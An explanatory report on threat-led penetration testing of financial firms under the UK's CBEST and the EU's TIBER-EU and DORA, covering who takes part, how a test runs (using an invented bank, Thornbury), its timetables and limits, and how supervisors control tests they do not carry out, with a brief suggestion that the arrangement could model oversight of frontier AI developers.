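# Threat-led penetration testing of banks (CBEST and TIBER-EU) and its use as a model for AI oversight

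## Why bank supervisors order simulated attacks

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is a simulated attack on the live computer systems of a bank or other financial firm. Specialists copy the methods of real attackers who are likely to target that particular firm, and almost nobody inside the firm knows that the attack is a test. A public authority orders and steers the test, and the firm hires and pays the specialists. The Bank of England launched a scheme of this kind, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required the most important financial firms to take such a test, generally at least every three years. The arrangement could also be a model for overseeing frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models.

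A financial supervisor orders the test. Supervisors license banks, check that they hold enough capital and ready cash to survive losses, inspect how managers run them and order changes where they find faults. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks and leaves most others to national authorities.

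Capital does little to help a bank whose payment system has stopped. In *Managing cyber risk*, the speech that launched the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, Andrew Gracie (2014) described finance as a network of operations as well as debts. Salary payments pass from one bank to another, and a securities trade settles only after settlement banks, clearing houses and custodians have each done their part. When one of these institutions fails, firms that were not attacked go without money or securities they were expecting.

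Supervisors had planned for fires and floods for years, but in a cyberattack, a person picks the target. Attackers can repeat a cheap attack against many firms and across borders, and one attack could disable both a firm's main site and its backup. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) adds that highly skilled attackers go for the most vulnerable links in the network, so even a well-defended bank depends on the defences of other firms in it.

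Gracie named no attack that had spread from bank to bank in this way. He argued from the structure of the system and the industry's own worries. In the Bank's 2013 survey of systemic risk, 24% of respondents cited operational risk, the highest share since the survey began, and cyberattack was the operational threat they mentioned most often.

In June 2013 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, recommended a programme to test and improve the sector's resilience to cyberattack. The Bank and the FCA began with a questionnaire asking the largest banks, investment firms, payment systems, clearing houses and exchanges how they managed cyber risk, and supervisors compared the answers. But Gracie conceded that a questionnaire is a form of self-assessment, and the Bank still did not know whether the defences that firms described would withstand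 an attack.

### From a scan to a simulated attack

Banks were already buying different kinds of security tests in 2014, and they still do. The differences between the tests are easiest to see on a single target, such as the system a bank uses to send payments.

The most mechanical test is a vulnerability scan, in which software checks a bank's payment servers for known flaws, such as a missing update, and lists any it finds without trying to exploit them. In an ordinary penetration test, a specialist attacks the payment system for an agreed period, usually with the knowledge of the staff who run it, and reports which flaws would actually let an intruder in.

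A red team exercise starts from the attacker's goal. The specialists have to gain the ability to send a payment, and they largely choose how. They might trick a helpdesk employee, follow someone with a pass into a branch, or find an administrator's password on a system unrelated to payments. The exercise also shows whether the bank's defenders notice and how they respond.

A threat-led test is a red team exercise in which analysts first work out who would want to harm a particular bank and how those people operate, and testers then imitate them. The Bank of England's tenth-anniversary review of CBEST lists highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders among those that testers had imitated. The European Union wrote this kind of testing into law in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which describes it as a "controlled, bespoke, intelligence-led (red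 team) test" of a firm's critical live systems.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which fills in the details of DORA, explains that conventional penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical flaws, often in a single system in isolation. They do not assess a full attack on a whole organisation, including its people, processes and technology. For example, a bank can pass every test of its payment servers and still lose control of them because an employee reset the wrong person's password.

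Threat-led tests are harder to run than the others for two reasons. They take place on live systems, because a copy would lack the real staff, habits and forgotten accounts that an intruder exploits. They also concentrate on critical functions, the services whose failure would do the most damage. UK supervisors call these "important business services". In EU law, a "critical or important function" is one whose disruption would materially impair the firm's finances, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with the conditions of its licence. The European Commission therefore warns that the tests could crash systems and lose or expose data.

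Threat-led tests supplement cheaper kinds of testing. Under DORA, all but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, using scans, penetration tests or other suitable methods. The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between threat-led tests because of the staff and money they require.

### Who takes part

A few senior people at the firm know about the test and manage it. They form the control team (the "Control Group" in CBEST, the "White Team" in older TIBER-EU documents). The Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, puts them at the top of the firm's reporting chain for security incidents. From there they can step in if a colleague mistakes the test for a real attack and is about to shut down a service or raise a wider alarm.

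The firm's defenders, called the blue team, do not know that a test is under way. According to the European Commission, people who expect an attack watch more closely than usual, so telling them would make the firm look better defended than it is.

The threat intelligence provider, which always comes from outside the firm, studies the likely attackers, finds out what they could learn about the firm, and writes the attack scenarios. The red team testers, usually also outsiders, carry out the attack and try to reach agreed targets, called flags, to prove that a real attacker could have done harm. DORA lets some firms use their own employees as testers, with the supervisor's approval, but the large banks under direct ECB supervision must hire outsiders.

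The supervisor employs none of these people. In CBEST both companies work under contract to the firm, although the Bank of England calls the exercise "regulator-led". In the EU the authority appoints a test manager, an official who follows a single test from start to finish. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the large banks it supervises, states that the test manager is not responsible for running the test or for its results.

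The European Commission expects the officials who manage these tests to have the skill to advise the firm and to challenge what the testers propose. Checking documents is not enough, because a supervisor without that skill could not tell a demanding test from an easy one.

### Where the skill sits

The schemes are based on the judgement that it would work badly for supervisors to employ their own attackers. The sources support most of that judgement, but not all of it.

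Few civil servants are skilled attackers. The ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024), a short paper for national authorities, describes even guiding such tests as "outside the usual skillset associated with supervision". Carrying one out takes more skill. Qualified companies can also be hard to find. In exceptional circumstances, the European Commission allows a firm to hire a provider that doesn't meet all the required criteria, as long as the firm deals with the added risk. This shows that the rule-makers expected shortages, but not how common shortages are. The Bank of England lists the availability of providers among the factors that determine how long a CBEST test takes.

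The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Gracie told the banks in 2014 that detailed rules would not work, since any fixed standard would soon fall behind the technology and the threats. Professional testers who break into systems for many clients are more likely to keep up than an inspector with a checklist.

Knowledge of the attackers is more evenly spread between government and the private sector. Governments have some intelligence that no company can sell, and Gracie presented this as a main attraction of CBEST, because UK government agencies would supply intelligence directly, alongside commercial providers. The private sector's advantage is therefore clearest in carrying out the simulated attacks.

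The supervisor sees the results of similar attacks on many firms, which no single tester does. From the start, the Bank planned to tell the whole sector which weaknesses the tests had found and how to fix them.

### From CBEST to compulsory tests

The Bank introduced CBEST to the industry in May 2014 and launched it formally on 10 June. CREST, the industry body that certifies testers, helped to write the standards for them. In a launch statement carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, CREST described the scheme as the first of its type led by a central bank. Its president, Ian Glover, argued that existing penetration tests gave good assurance against traditional attacks but did not address more sophisticated ones on critical assets. CREST represents companies that sell such tests, so Glover was not a neutral source, but the Commission made much the same distinction in its 2025 rules.

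Participation in CBEST was voluntary in 2014 but is less so now. According to the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's guide, a test can begin when supervisors request one, either as part of their regular work or after an incident, or when a firm proposes one and supervisors agree. The most recent round that the Bank has reviewed included insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms as well as banks.

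CBEST suits firms whose failure could destabilise the financial system. Other firms can use STAR-FS, a lighter version that the supervisors and CREST set out in the Bank of England's *STAR-FS UK Implementation Guide* (2024). The firm manages the test itself, using commercially available threat intelligence, and sends the supervisor a summary and a plan for fixing any weaknesses. A firm can also start a test on its own initiative, and supervisors may accept the result for their own purposes if the firm tells them about the test and gives them a say in its scope.

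In continental Europe, a bank with offices in several countries could face several incompatible testing schemes. The ECB and the EU's national central banks wrote TIBER-EU and published it in May 2018 so that an authority in one country could rely on a test that another had overseen. Testing was voluntary. According to the ECB's launch announcement, which Markets Media reproduced, authorities and firms would decide if and when to test. By September 2024, according to the ECB, 16 countries had implemented the framework and firms had completed more than 100 tests. The ECB's web page *What is TIBER-EU?* now lists 20 countries, including Norway and Iceland, which are outside the EU.

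Other financial centres have adopted similar schemes. Hong Kong has iCAST, and Canada's banking supervisor published a framework involving much the same parties in its advisory on "intelligence-led cyber resilience testing" (OSFI, 2023). The G7 governments have agreed common principles, which HM Treasury's *G7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2023) presents as a way to make national schemes more compatible.

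DORA turned the European practice into a duty. The EU adopted the law in December 2022 and it has applied since 17 January 2025. The duty falls on a small share of firms, and lawmakers wanted it to reach only those whose technology is mature enough for such a test. Under the European Commission's rules, the list starts with:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or nationally
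- central securities depositories and central counterparties, which hold securities and stand between buyers and sellers
- payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years
- the largest electronic money institutions, trading venues and insurers.

An authority can exempt firms on this list whose risks do not justify a test, and can add other firms whose risks do.

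TIBER-EU is still used as the handbook for these compulsory tests. It explains how firms can meet the requirements of DORA and the Commission's rules, which, unlike TIBER-EU, are binding and prevail where the texts conflict. The ECB revised TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match those requirements. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025), the main changes included strict deadlines and compulsory purple teaming, in which testers and defenders work through attacks together.

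A voluntary test and a compulsory one can therefore involve the same parties and the same steps. Neither is graded pass or fail. If a compulsory test followed the rules, the authority issues an attestation saying so, which authorities in other EU countries can rely on. DORA states that the attestation is not an endorsement of the firm's security. A large bank can still volunteer for a TIBER-EU test through its national authority, if that authority has adopted the framework. However, the ECB will not count the test towards the bank's duty under DORA, and the date of the next compulsory test does not change.

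## How a test runs, from notification to remediation

A CBEST test has four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. TIBER-EU and DORA have three because they combine the intelligence work and the attack in one testing phase, but the order of events is almost the same. Suppose UK supervisors choose Thornbury, an invented British bank, and want to test its customer payments service.

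### The letter and the scope

Supervisors write to Thornbury to request the test and ask the bank to contact its supervision team within 40 working days. The bank appoints a coordinator, who proposes a few colleagues to form the control team. The Bank of England wants only people the test can't do without, usually one expert for each system. Supervisors have to approve any change in the team's membership. The team chooses a code name unrelated to the bank's own and uses it in all messages and documents about the test.

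Supervisors and the control team then agree on the scope. Supervisors identify the critical functions, in this case only payments. The control team proposes the systems on which payments depend and justifies each choice by the damage an attack on that system could do. At Thornbury, these could be the software staff use to approve large payments, the link to the national payment network and the database of customers' payment records.

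The two sides also decide what harm the testers will attempt. Security specialists distinguish between attacks on confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (stopping a service). Thornbury's testers will try to copy payment records, create a payment that no customer ordered, and gain the access they would need to cut the link to the payment network. A senior executive accountable for the test signs the scope document.

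In the EU, the bank first proposes which functions to test. Under the European Commission's rules, it must list all its critical functions and explain why each is included or excluded. It has to consider how much other firms depend on a function and how easily someone else could take it over. The Commission also mentions a function's symbolic or political status, presumably because some attackers care more about causing a visible failure than about money. The bank's board approves the scope before the authority does.

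A large bank may have too many critical functions for a single test, and the ECB suggests including at most ten. Testers might not attack all ten, because their route depends on the results of the intelligence work.

### Hiring the testers

While it settles the scope, Thornbury invites bids from threat intelligence companies and testers that hold CBEST accreditation. The intelligence phase cannot start until the bank confirms to supervisors that it has contracts with both.

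The contracts protect the testers as well as the bank. Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, so the testers must make sure they have permission for the systems in scope. The contracts also set out how the testers will protect the bank's data and whom they will call if something goes wrong.

### Working out who would attack

The bank, Thornbury, first gives the threat intelligence provider an overview of the systems in scope, its own assessment of the threats it faces and details of recent incidents. Testers call this a "grey box" approach, as opposed to a "black box" test, in which they start with no inside information. The Bank of England defends the approach by arguing that real attackers may prepare for months, and that knowledge of a bank's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain by legal and ethical means.

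The provider then writes two reports. The targeting report covers what an attacker could learn about Thornbury, including what the bank publishes and what it has leaked by accident. In the EU, the provider has to look for employees' usernames and passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, and vulnerable software. In CBEST, the provider avoids direct contact with the bank's systems as far as it can, because the bank's security staff might notice.

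The threat intelligence report covers the attackers. It ranks the groups most likely to target the bank, describes their aims and methods, and sets out scenarios. The scenarios are fictional, but the provider models them on real attacks and concentrates on what is probable. For Thornbury, it might propose these:

- Organised criminals take over staff accounts and send themselves money.
- A group working for a foreign state tries to stop payments during a political crisis.
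- A contractor with legitimate access to the bank's systems steals customers' payment records.

The contractor is included because the Bank of England wants every test to at least consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier. Both start inside the network, where a bank's defences may be weaker than at its edge.

If the provider finds a serious weakness before the attack begins, it must tell the control team at once, and the bank is free to repair it. The testers can later act as if the weakness were still open, so that reporting it early doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

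European banks choose from a longer list of scenarios. The provider presents the list, and the leader of the control team selects at least three after hearing from the testers and the authority's test manager. Together, the scenarios must cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. One scenario, which the ECB calls "scenario-X", may depart from known threats and use methods that experts expect to see but nobody has used yet.

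### The golden thread

The testers turn the scenarios into a draft attack plan. Supervisors organise a three-hour validation workshop with the control team and both companies, and receive the intelligence reports at least a week beforehand. At the workshop, the intelligence provider presents its findings, supervisors comment on them, and the testers explain how they plan to carry out the scenarios. The provider finalises the reports only after addressing the supervisors' comments. Responsibility then passes from the provider to the testers.

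At the workshop, the testers have to show how their plan relates to the bank's critical functions. The Bank of England calls this connection the "golden thread". It ties every attack step to a scenario and every scenario to a critical function. For one of Thornbury's scenarios, it might run as follows:

1. **Critical function:** customers' payments.
2. **System:** the software in which staff approve large payments.
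3. **Harm:** someone creates a payment that no customer ordered (an attack on integrity).
4. **Scenario:** organised criminals take over staff accounts to send themselves money.
5. **Flag:** the testers get a harmless test payment approved without the help of any genuine employee.
6. **Attack step:** the testers gain control of one approver's account.

Anyone who doubts the value of a step in the test can trace it back to the service it threatens. Without that link, testers might choose a system because it is easy to break into, even if no likely attacker would want it. A long list of weaknesses found this way would be of little use in judging the risk to payments.

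If the criminals and the state-backed group would enter the bank in the same way, the testers can carry out the opening steps once and then pursue different flags.

But it narrows the test. Testers often see other promising routes outside the agreed scope. The Bank of England encourages firms to test these routes later, but until a firm does, nobody knows whether they would have worked.

The EU requires much the same links. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers should explain for each scenario which critical function and systems it threatens, who the attacker is and what they want, and how the flags relate to the function. They should also prepare several routes to each flag in case the first fails.

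### The attack

An attack has three broad parts, which the ECB calls "in, through and out". Thornbury's testers first need a foothold, which they might get by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system. They then move from system to system, gaining more access as they go. Once they reach the payment software, they try to capture the flag, record the evidence and withdraw.

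All this happens on the systems that customers are using. CBEST allows exceptions only for legal or ethical reasons.

The testers can improvise methods that the plan doesn't mention. If Thornbury's staff block one route, the testers should look for another, as a real attacker would. Under the European Commission's rules, however, they need approval from both the control team and the test manager to change the timetable, the scope, the target systems or the flags.

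Testers usually report to the control team and supervisors once a week. They explain which flags they have captured, which they have missed and what problems they expect. The ECB recommends daily contact as well, especially at critical moments.

### Keeping the secret

Thornbury's defenders do their normal jobs throughout, and small slips could alert them to the test. The ECB suggests, for example, that testers warn the control team not to visit certain web addresses used in the attack, because a visit could look suspicious. Realistic insider attacks are harder to hide, because they may need genuine user accounts, working laptops and the cooperation of some staff. CBEST postpones its assessment of the bank's own intelligence staff until the attack is over, because the questions would reveal the test.

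If the defenders notice the attack, that reflects well on the bank but complicates the test. They will treat it as a real incident and may want to call the police or warn other banks, so the control team has to step in quietly.

Before it acts, the control team has to be sure that the intruders are the testers, because criminals could attack during the same weeks. The ECB therefore wants testers to hand over in advance, as far as possible, the web domains, email addresses and other digital traces they will use. The control team can then compare these with what the defenders have found.

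In the EU, the control team must then propose a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test manager has to agree. If no such way exists, the European Commission allows a limited form of purple teaming as a last resort. In one version, called "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers and then let them carry on. Time spent this way still counts towards the minimum length of the attack, even though the defenders now know about the test.

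### Help for stalled testers

Suppose that after five weeks the testers still haven't found a way into Thornbury. A criminal gang could keep trying for another year, but the testers can't. If they spent all their remaining time trying to get in, the bank would learn nothing about its internal defences.

The control team can therefore give the testers a leg-up, for example by telling them how a system works or giving them an ordinary employee's account from which to continue the attack. In CBEST, supervisors must agree to this "de-chaining", and the testers must note it in their report. In the EU, the control team and the test manager must approve it.

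Before the attack starts, the testers and the control team prepare a plan that lists the leg-ups the testers may need and the date by which they will need each one. If the testers miss a milestone, the control team should be ready to help without delay and without alerting colleagues who might wonder why someone is creating a new account. The ECB does not allow the control team to help by handing over a flag directly or switching off security controls.

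Leg-ups change what a captured flag proves. If Thornbury's testers get a false payment approved after starting from an account that the bank gave them, they have shown that its internal controls are weak, but not that an outsider could have obtained the account. Needing a leg-up doesn't prove that the outer defences are strong either, because the testers may have run out of time or failed to understand the bank's business. Readers need to know which flags the testers captured without help, and both schemes require the reports to record any help given.

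### Protecting the live systems

Both the testers and the bank's defenders, the blue team, can do damage by accident. The European Commission tells banks to plan for the risk that the blue team interrupts a critical service or corrupts data while fighting off the attack. For example, Thornbury's defenders might disconnect a payment server to keep an intruder out, which would leave customers unable to pay their bills.

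The control team has to assess such risks before the attack and keep the assessment up to date. It should check that the bank can restore the systems in scope from backups. It can also have the testers avoid busy periods. The ECB gives the example of when quarterly financial statements are due, since work on the same systems could conflict with the test.

The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears that a system could fail. In CBEST the halt is temporary, while the ECB also allows the team to stop a test completely. Discovering a real intruder is another reason to pause. If the testers find a critical weakness, the bank can start repairing it while the test continues, as long as it disturbs the test as little as possible and keeps the test secret.

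After the attack, the testers have to remove their software and any hidden ways back into the network, delete the passwords they collected and tell the bank which accounts they broke into. Backups need particular attention because one made during the test could contain the testers' tools, and restoring it months later could bring them back. The ECB would ideally have the cleanup wait until the testers and defenders have gone through the attack together, so that the traces are still there to examine.

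The Bank of England and the ECB describe these precautions in detail but do not estimate how often tests disrupt live services, so it is hard to judge how well the precautions work.

### Reports, replay and purple teaming

CBEST testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of the end of the attack. It includes one summary for the board and another for technical managers, and describes how far the testers got in each scenario. Personal data and technical details, such as server names, must be removed before the report goes to supervisors.

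The testers also interview Thornbury's defenders and assess how well they detected and responded to the attack. The intelligence provider assesses the bank's own threat intelligence staff in a similar way. The bank first scores itself and gathers evidence, and the provider then challenges the scores. Supervisors receive both assessments without the bank vetting the results.

Everyone on the project then meets for a review workshop, where the control team can point out mistakes in the draft report. The testers say what else they think they could have achieved with more time and money. The Bank of England wants to hear this because real attackers have fewer limits. It is an expert estimate, and nobody can check it the way they can check a captured flag.

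The EU gives the defenders a larger role. When the attack ends, the leader of the control team tells them it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders use it to write their own, matching each step of the attack with what they detected and what their systems recorded. The defenders' report is due within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

Within the same ten weeks, the two teams replay the attack step by step and compare what each of them did. At Thornbury, they might discover that the bank's software had raised an alert when the testers took over the approver's account, but an overworked analyst had closed it. The testers could not have known about the alert, and the defenders might never have connected it with the false payment.

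The testers and defenders then hold a purple teaming exercise together. They choose subjects the attack left open, such as a route the testers had no time to try or a scenario they could not finish. They can discuss these around a table or try them on live systems. Because the defenders know what is coming, the exercise is a better guide to what they can detect than to what they would notice in an ordinary week.

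The bank then writes a summary for its senior managers and the authorities. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the summary should cover the flags that testers captured and missed, the leg-ups they received and the steps that defenders detected. It must link the attack scenarios to the critical functions in the scope, and it should also mention controls that the testers could not get past. The ECB wants the bank to leave out technical details of its weaknesses because attackers could use them.

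### The remediation plan

Thornbury now has to decide what to repair. Under CBEST, the bank drafts a remediation plan, supervisors comment on it, and the two sides agree on changes. DORA requires a plan that covers every finding. For each finding, the bank must describe the weakness and its root cause, set out what it will do and by when, name the staff or department responsible, and explain the risk of doing nothing.

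The plan addresses root causes as well as quick repairs. Thornbury could change the stolen account's password in a few minutes, but if the testers obtained the account because the helpdesk resets passwords without checking who is calling, another attacker could do the same the next day. The Bank of England also expects firms to use the findings to check areas that the test did not cover.

Supervisors track the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if the plan requires it, and the bank must confirm officially when it has completed each action. Supervisors also meet the testers and the intelligence provider to discuss how the test went, and later publish anonymised findings from many tests for the whole sector.

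### How long it takes

The official timetables look further apart than they are, because the UK and the EU divide up the work differently.

| Stage | CBEST (indicative) | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks, including a draft attack plan and the validation workshop | About 4 weeks (European Commission) or 4 to 6 weeks (ECB) |
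| Attack plan | Part of the phases above and below | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including final planning, reports and review | At least 12 weeks of active testing |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | Up to 10 weeks for reports and joint exercises, then up to 8 weeks for the summary and remediation plan |

The indicated lengths of the four CBEST phases add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, but the Bank of England says the average test takes around 9 to 12 months. The length depends on the availability of providers, how efficiently the firm hires them, and what the remediation plan involves. A bank that takes all 40 working days to answer the letter has used eight weeks, more than the six indicated for the whole initiation phase.

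Testing can also overrun the 14 weeks, which are only a guide. The Bank of England wants firms to consider an extension if the testers haven't completed the scenarios. It doesn't publish a breakdown of the delays, so it is unclear which of these causes matters most. The average presumably leaves out the months when supervisors track repairs, since those alone could take most of a year.

CBEST's ten weeks for intelligence cover more work than the European Commission's four. The Commission's figure is only the time that providers typically spend gathering intelligence, whereas CBEST's includes two drafts of each report, workshops and a first version of the attack plan. The ECB counts the plan separately, and adding it brings the European work to six to nine weeks. European providers also get a head start if their country's authorities have produced a general report on threats to its financial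 sector.

The EU's 12-week minimum may require a longer attack than CBEST's 14-week timetable provides. The 12 weeks exclude writing the plan and the report, while the 14 weeks include final planning, the draft report and the review workshop. If the testers take two weeks to write the report, at most 12 weeks remain for everything else, so the attack would be shorter than the EU minimum. However, a CBEST test with a large scope can run longer, and the Bank of England warns firms not to let the timetable limit the test.

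European tests can take much longer overall. A bank that used all the time allowed for preparation and closure, but only the minimum for the attack, would need 62 to 65 weeks, plus time for the test manager to assess the reports.

### How testers differ from real attackers

Because some attacks are too dangerous for a live system, a CBEST test usually leaves out physical attacks and denial of service, in which attackers flood a service with traffic until it stops responding. The EU instead lets each country decide whether testers may break into a bank's premises, for example to plant a device on its network, provided that the bank agrees and the testers stay within the law.

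Testers may not carry out a destructive attack in full, so those who imitate the state-backed group must stop once they reach the point from which they could shut down Thornbury's payments. The Bank of England concedes that this has less impact than a full test. It proves that an attacker could get that far, but not how long payments would be down or whether the bank's staff could restore them under pressure. European tests have the same gap, because testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, even though at least one scenario must threaten the availability of a service.

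Testers also have less time than the people they imitate, and they have to obey the law. A criminal gang can threaten an employee's family or pay an administrator for a password. The ECB wants contracts to forbid testers from bribing, blackmailing or threatening staff.

Inside information and leg-ups are meant to make up for these handicaps. The ECB's standard is that an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and fewer scruples. This is reasonable, but it relies on judgement, because nobody can measure how long a real gang would have needed. The bank will look safer than it is if it helps too little, but with too much help the testers may succeed where most criminals would have given up.

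The introduction to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* describes CBEST as testing that "mirrors realistic adversarial behaviours". That is a fair description of the methods, which testers copy from real attacks. It is less accurate for attackers' patience, ruthlessness and willingness to cause damage, where the Bank's guide acknowledges the limits.

The bank therefore learns more from a captured flag than from a missed one. If Thornbury's testers capture a flag without help, a real attacker with similar skills could probably do the same. If they miss it, the bank learns only that one team, working within the law, failed to capture it in a few months. The ECB calls these tests snapshots and does not regard them as comprehensive assessments.

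Banks can examine some of the missing attacks in other ways. The Bank of England advises firms to explore them outside CBEST and sees the review workshop as a chance to involve the staff who plan for disruptions. The ECB suggests including a business continuity exercise in purple teaming. Thornbury's staff could then practise running the bank without its payment system while the real system stays on.

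## How a supervisor controls a test it does not carry out

A supervisor can direct a threat-led test without employing the people who carry it out. It does so by making certain decisions itself, such as whether a bank takes a test, what the testers may target and whether the test counts. Its control depends on which decisions it makes and whether it knows enough to make them well.

### Who decides what

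For CBEST, the Bank of England divides the work in a table of about 40 tasks, which shows who carries out each task ("responsible"), who answers for it ("accountable"), who gives an opinion ("consulted") and who is only told about it ("informed").

Supervisors are accountable for only two of the tasks: deciding that a firm will take a test and notifying the firm by letter. The firm's executive sponsor, the senior manager who oversees the test, is accountable for almost all the others.

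Supervisors and the firm accept the scope together. The firm then consults supervisors and hires the threat intelligence provider and the testers. The control team accepts the testers' finished attack plan, which supervisors receive only for information. Supervisors take the lead again at the end, when they must accept the remediation plan and check that the firm carries it out.

Supervisors have more influence than the table suggests, because they can press for changes to the draft plan at the validation workshop. However, they have no formal veto over the final version. If Thornbury, the invented British bank, accepted a weaker plan after the workshop, supervisors would presumably have to rely on their ordinary authority over the bank.

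EU authorities do have that veto. Under the European Commission's rules, the attack cannot start until both the control team and the authority have approved the plan. The authority can also stop a bank from signing a contract with a company that does not meet the legal criteria. It must agree to the end date too, so a bank cannot call off the attack just as the testers approach a flag.

| Decision | CBEST | DORA and TIBER-EU |
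|---|---|---|
| Whether a firm takes a test | Supervisors decide | Authority decides, using criteria set in law |
| Control team | Firm proposes; supervisors approve any changes | Firm proposes; authority validates |
| Scope | Supervisors name the services, firm proposes the systems, both accept | Firm proposes; authority approves |
| Companies hired | Firm chooses accredited companies after consulting supervisors | Firm chooses; authority can object |
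| Threat intelligence report | Firm accepts it once the provider has addressed supervisors' comments | Authority approves |
| Attack plan | Firm accepts; supervisors receive it for information | Firm and authority both approve |
| Remediation plan | Supervisors accept it and track the repairs | Firm submits it; supervisors follow up |

Most of the EU approvals let the authority reject a proposal but not substitute its own. For example, if the control team's leader picks weak attack scenarios, the authority can reject the report that contains them but cannot pick others itself. The European Commission limited the approvals to documents and decisions that directly affect the test, to avoid overloading the authorities.

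The EU texts are less clear about repairs. A bank must submit its remediation plan, but the European Commission's rules do not explicitly require the authority to approve it. The ECB's framework refers to the authority approving the plan before issuing the attestation, but its responsibility table lists the authority only as "informed". For the largest banks in the euro area, the ECB leaves it to the bank's regular supervisors to assess the plan after the test.

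### Seeing inside the test

Approving documents gives a supervisor little control if it knows only what the firm being tested chooses to reveal. CBEST addresses this through the firm's contracts with the threat intelligence provider and the testers, which the supervisor does not sign. The Bank of England drafts standard clauses that the firm adds to these contracts. The clauses require the firm to give supervisors, on request, every draft and final document the companies produce, along with supporting information. The firm must also leave supervisors enough time to review the reports.

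Drafts are useful because a final report does not show what the bank and the testers disagreed about. Suppose the testers first rated a flaw in Thornbury's payment software critical, but the final rating is moderate. Supervisors with both versions can ask who changed the rating and why. There may be a good reason, since control teams are allowed to correct mistakes. But the draft also reaches supervisors through the bank, so they cannot be certain it is the first version.

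Meetings give supervisors a more direct view. In addition to the weekly updates and workshops, they can call a meeting halfway through the intelligence work. CBEST's responsibility table gives the firm no part in the final debrief with the two companies, but the minimum criteria in the same guide list the firm as a participant. Testers would probably speak more freely about the firm if it were not present.

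In the EU, the control team must give the test manager any information about the test on request. The ECB also wants the test manager to be able to contact the testers and the intelligence provider directly. If the bank and the test manager cannot agree on an important matter, such as a departure from the agreed scope, each can take it to their superiors, for example the bank's chief risk officer or the head of the authority's testing team.

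CBEST also relies on the bank and the companies it hires to report each other. The companies must tell supervisors if they suspect the bank has manipulated the test. The Bank of England's examples of manipulation include leaving a vulnerable system out of the scope, warning the defenders, altering the final report and pressing the testers for a favourable result.

A bank that suspects its testers of manipulation reports them to CREST, the industry body, which investigates. The bank goes to supervisors if the testers use unqualified staff or lose their accreditation. Supervisors therefore hear directly about a dishonest bank but not about dishonest testers, because those complaints go first to CREST, whose members sell the tests.

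These duties work best when the two sides have conflicting interests. But a tester who reports a bank may lose a client, and neither side has a reason to report an easy test that suits them both. The Bank of England's guide gives no figures on how often anyone has made such a report.

### No pass mark

The strongest sanction in the EU is to withhold the attestation, which records the dates of the test, the length of the attack in days, the critical functions in scope and any the testers did not get to. It also states whether the bank used its own employees as testers and lists the documents the authority examined. It does not include a grade or the number of flags the testers captured.

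A bank can lose its attestation because of how it ran the test, but not because the testers broke in. The ECB allows a test manager to invalidate a test if there are strong signs of foul play, if someone has compromised the test through gross negligence, or if its quality, safety or secrecy has suffered. The test manager can also invalidate it if the testers repeatedly fail to do their job. The test manager should warn the bank early enough for it to fix the problem.

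If the bank does not do so, the ECB can end the test and require a new one. The bank may still finish the original test for its own benefit, but it won't count towards the legal duty. For a large bank, repeating a test could mean another year of work and a second set of fees.

CBEST has no pass mark either. The Bank of England's guide describes no attestation, but it sets minimum criteria that a test must meet to be recognised as a CBEST test, such as using live systems and accredited companies.

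A fair pass mark would be hard to set for tests like these. Banks face different attackers, put different services in scope and give their testers different amounts of help, so the same number of captured flags could mean different things at two banks.

Not grading the test also gives banks less reason to obstruct the testers, but the results can still hurt them. UK supervisors use the results to form a view of the bank's security, and repairs can be expensive. The ECB wants a test to be both a learning experience for the bank and "an effective supervisory tool". Those aims can conflict, because a bank learns most from a test that exposes its worst weaknesses, and its supervisor then learns about them too.

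### The skill a supervisor needs

Test managers have to be able to challenge what the testers propose. EU authorities must appoint a test manager and at least one alternate for every test, and the European Commission reports that experience with TIBER-EU showed the value of having two. The ECB expects the test manager to have cyber expertise, experience in the financial sector and in project management, and a good knowledge of the tested bank's business. Other specialists from the authority can help with particular steps. In the UK, CBEST teams include both supervisors and cyber specialists.

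An attack plan shows why supervisors need this expertise. Suppose Thornbury's testers propose to get in by sending staff a fake message about their pensions. A specialist would ask whether the criminals in the scenario work this way, and what the testers will do if the bank's filters block the message. The specialist would also check that the leg-up planned for that case would not let the testers bypass the controls the test is supposed to examine. An official without this knowledge could confirm that the plan has a section on leg-ups, but might approve a test that was bound to show very little.

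Supervisors already depend a good deal on outside experts. The Bank of England describes the testers' assessment of a bank's defenders as an "unbiased opinion" for the regulator. An authority could also pay a second security company to criticise an attack plan, but it would still need someone on its own staff who could tell whether the criticism was sound. The second company might also be selling tests to the same banks.

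The authority must still decide for itself which services matter most to the financial system, whether a bank has a good reason for leaving one out, whether a leak has ruined a test, and whether the proposed repairs are enough. Some of these decisions depend on confidential knowledge of other banks. The authority uses public powers to make all of them, so it has to answer for them even when it takes advice.

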